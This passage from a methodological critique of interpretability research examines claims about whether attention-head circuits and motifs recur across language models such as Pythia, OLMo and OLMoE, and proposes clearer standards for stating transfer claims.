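When they compared connections weighted by importance instead, the curve was smoother, as we would expect if many of the swaps involved marginal components. They don't report repeated searches on a single checkpoint, which would test this. Some swaps were certainly real. For example, they measured head 4.6's behaviour directly and found that it lost its name-mover role.

Researchers can also conclude that a motif is absent when their tool has missed it. One way to find induction heads is to sort every head by its strongest attention pattern. This works badly in larger models, where many heads attend mainly to the first token of the text. Xu counts 54% of all heads in Pythia 1B as such heads, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo. An induction head that attends most strongly to the first token is grouped with them and not counted as an induction head.

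The companion preprint therefore recommends that researchers score every head on the pattern they are looking for, even if another pattern is stronger in that head. It is unclear whether Xu did this for the indirect-object task, because one passage defines the induction group by each head's strongest pattern and another defines it by the induction score alone. Removing that group lowered performance by only 1 to 3 points in the three models, which could suggest that induction plays almost no part in the task. But if the group excluded heads with two functions, the small drop could instead mean that the ablation left important induction heads in place.

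### A criterion that hardly any pair could meet

Xu's broadest statement against recurring circuits is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share a primary cause at the same effect size. We have already seen an exception on the city task, but a deeper problem is that Xu doesn't say how close two effects must be to count as the same. If they have to agree to the nearest point, even two training runs of one model would probably not match. A fair criterion would be based on how much the effect varies between such runs, but Xu had only one run of each model.

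Most of the comparisons also have nothing to do with transfer between models. Twelve combinations make 66 pairs, and only 12 of those pairs compare two models on the same task. Among these 12, the number of matches depends on the measure and on which results count. Here is the most favourable pair for each task:

| Task | Possible shared cause | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo, if only groups in the table of random draws count | About 36% of accuracy in both |
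| Cities | Previous-token heads in OLMo and OLMoE | About 41% of accuracy in both |
| Date ranges | Heads that attend to the starting year in OLMo and OLMoE, judged by logit difference | 40% and 49% of the logit difference |
| Sequences | Previous-token heads in Pythia and OLMoE, if heads that fail the random control don't count | 36% and 75% of accuracy |

The city task is the clearest exception. The two losses differ in percentage points but are nearly equal as a share of each model's baseline, which is 79.0% in OLMo and 91.0% in OLMoE.

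For date ranges, the match is hard to see from accuracy alone. Removing the heads that attend to the starting year lowers OLMo's accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the valid years still score higher than the invalid ones. But the average gap between them falls from 5.0 to about 3.0. In OLMoE, the same ablation lowers the gap by 2.33. Removing the previous-token heads, which Xu names as the primary cause based on accuracy, lowers it slightly less, by 2.21.

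For sequences, Xu chose heads that attend to the current item, as successor heads do, and removing the top five in Pythia caused a drop of 38 points. But removing random heads from the same layers caused an average drop of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the chosen heads do not meet Xu's criterion. The top one, head 3.5, gives only 7% of its attention to the current item and 91% to the one before. The companion preprint uses the same head as its example of a previous-token head. Apart from the chosen group, removing previous-token heads causes the largest reported drop in Pythia. These heads are also the primary cause in OLMoE, where their effect is much larger.

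This table shows that the count of zero depends on particular choices of measure, control and tolerance. Xu could have made these choices before comparing the models. The table isn't evidence that circuits recur, because each row uses whichever reading favours a match, and someone determined to find matches could do the same with many data sets.

### How a test of methods became a finding about circuits

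Confusion between the claims can also spread through citations. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether established techniques work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and analysed a circuit in that model only. In the related-work section, Xu wrongly describes them as testing whether findings about circuits in small models carry over to Chinchilla, and as finding that the same task uses different heads.

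Lieberum and colleagues could not have compared the model they studied with smaller models from the same family, because those can't do the task. Circuit analysis had not been applied to multiple-choice questions before, so there was no known circuit in another small model to compare with either. They list as an open question whether different models implement the same or similar algorithms.

They came closest to a comparison when they repeated the analysis in the same model on questions that require only matching a word to an option. They found largely the same components as on the exam questions, including the same correct letter heads. This result concerns one model, and it suggests stable components rather than different ones.

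In the companion preprint, Xu again cites the Chinchilla paper, along with one by Marks and colleagues, for the statement that different model families produce different circuits for the same task. Xu then says the induction results replicate this observation and the indirect-object results sharpen it. This presents a test of methods as a finding about circuits that later work appears to confirm.

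The statement may still be true. For example, GPT-2 small and the Pythia models differ in one part of their indirect-object circuits. But a reader counting the papers that support it would include one that has no evidence on the question. The title, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, may have contributed to the mistake, since readers can easily take "circuit analysis" to mean a set of results about circuits rather than a technique.

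### Are the three claims points on one scale?

The best argument against separating the claims is that they differ only in degree. If we keep adding detail to a motif, we eventually specify every role, connection and causal weight, and the motif becomes a circuit. Sun and Toneva's theory seems to support this view. At one extreme, the high-level variables are the circuit's own components, and only that circuit fits the interpretation. At the other, one variable stands for the entire model, and every model with the same outputs fits. Congruity also gives intermediate scores, such as the average of 0.43 among the sorting networks. Perhaps researchers should report how similar two models are and stop arguing about which kind of transfer occurred.

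This is right about motifs and circuits. No natural boundary separates a detailed motif from a loosely described circuit, and the requirement that every component have a counterpart is a convention. Xu compares the situation to vision, saying that it evolved to use different protein families in vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods. But all three groups detect light with opsins, and they mostly differ in which branch of the opsin family they use to see. Whether they share "the protein for vision" therefore depends on how finely we describe the protein.

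The argument doesn't work for methods. On a single scale, anything that passes a strict test also passes the looser ones, but a method can work on two models that share neither motif nor circuit and fail on two that share both. Xu's experiments gave scores of 3 of 3 for the method and 0 of 3 for the primary cause, and no single degree of similarity could express both.

Causal weight can also vary while the description stays the same, as Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads on tasks with worked examples. A single score would combine the matching pattern and the different effect in a way that a reader could not separate. Similarly, a reader could not tell from the Pythia family's 0.73 that the smallest model lacks duplicate-token heads.

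### What a transfer claim should state

Most of the mistakes above would have been easier to avoid, or at least to notice, if the claim had come with five pieces of information. Here they are for the heads that attend to the repeated name in Xu's three models:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Which claim | One step of a motif recurs |
| Level of description | Some heads attend from the last word to the repeated name, and the model needs them; how they act on the answer is left open |
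| Models covered | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, with one training run of each |
| Baseline | First choice correct on 90.4%, 87.8% and 58.6% of prompts; logit differences of 4.00, 3.64 and 3.95 |
| Control | Ten random sets of heads from the same layers, for accuracy only; the chosen heads matter clearly more in Pythia and OLMo |

With the baseline, readers can convert a loss into a share of the original performance and see the match on the city task. The right control for an ablation is a set of random heads, while for a comparison of two circuits it is the overlap between repeated searches on one model.

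The list of models matters because a regularity can fail in models just outside it. In the companion preprint's abstract, Xu reports that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work across an eightfold range of model sizes. A related measure is the share of heads whose induction score is higher than 99% of the scores for random positions. This share is 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, but 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 27.3% in OLMoE and 4.7% in OLMo 1B. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar size, but only in the body of the preprint. A reader of the abstract alone might expect nearly four times as many such heads in OLMo 1B as Xu found.

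A method claim should also say which settings came from the source model. Xu handled this well for the induction threshold. It came from Pythia 410M, where removing all heads with a score of at least 50 reduced task performance to zero. Xu first used the same threshold on the three larger models, then tested other values on each. The original threshold captured 94% of the full effect in Pythia 1B, 95% in OLMo and all of it in OLMoE.

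In this form, the claim about the Pythia models would be that the 160-million and 2.8-billion-parameter versions share three steps on simple indirect-object sentences, and that only the larger one also uses duplicate-token heads. It would also state that the evidence comes from one training run of each model, without a comparison to random heads. This is less convenient than saying that interpreting the smaller model is enough, but a researcher can use it to decide which heads to look for in the larger one.
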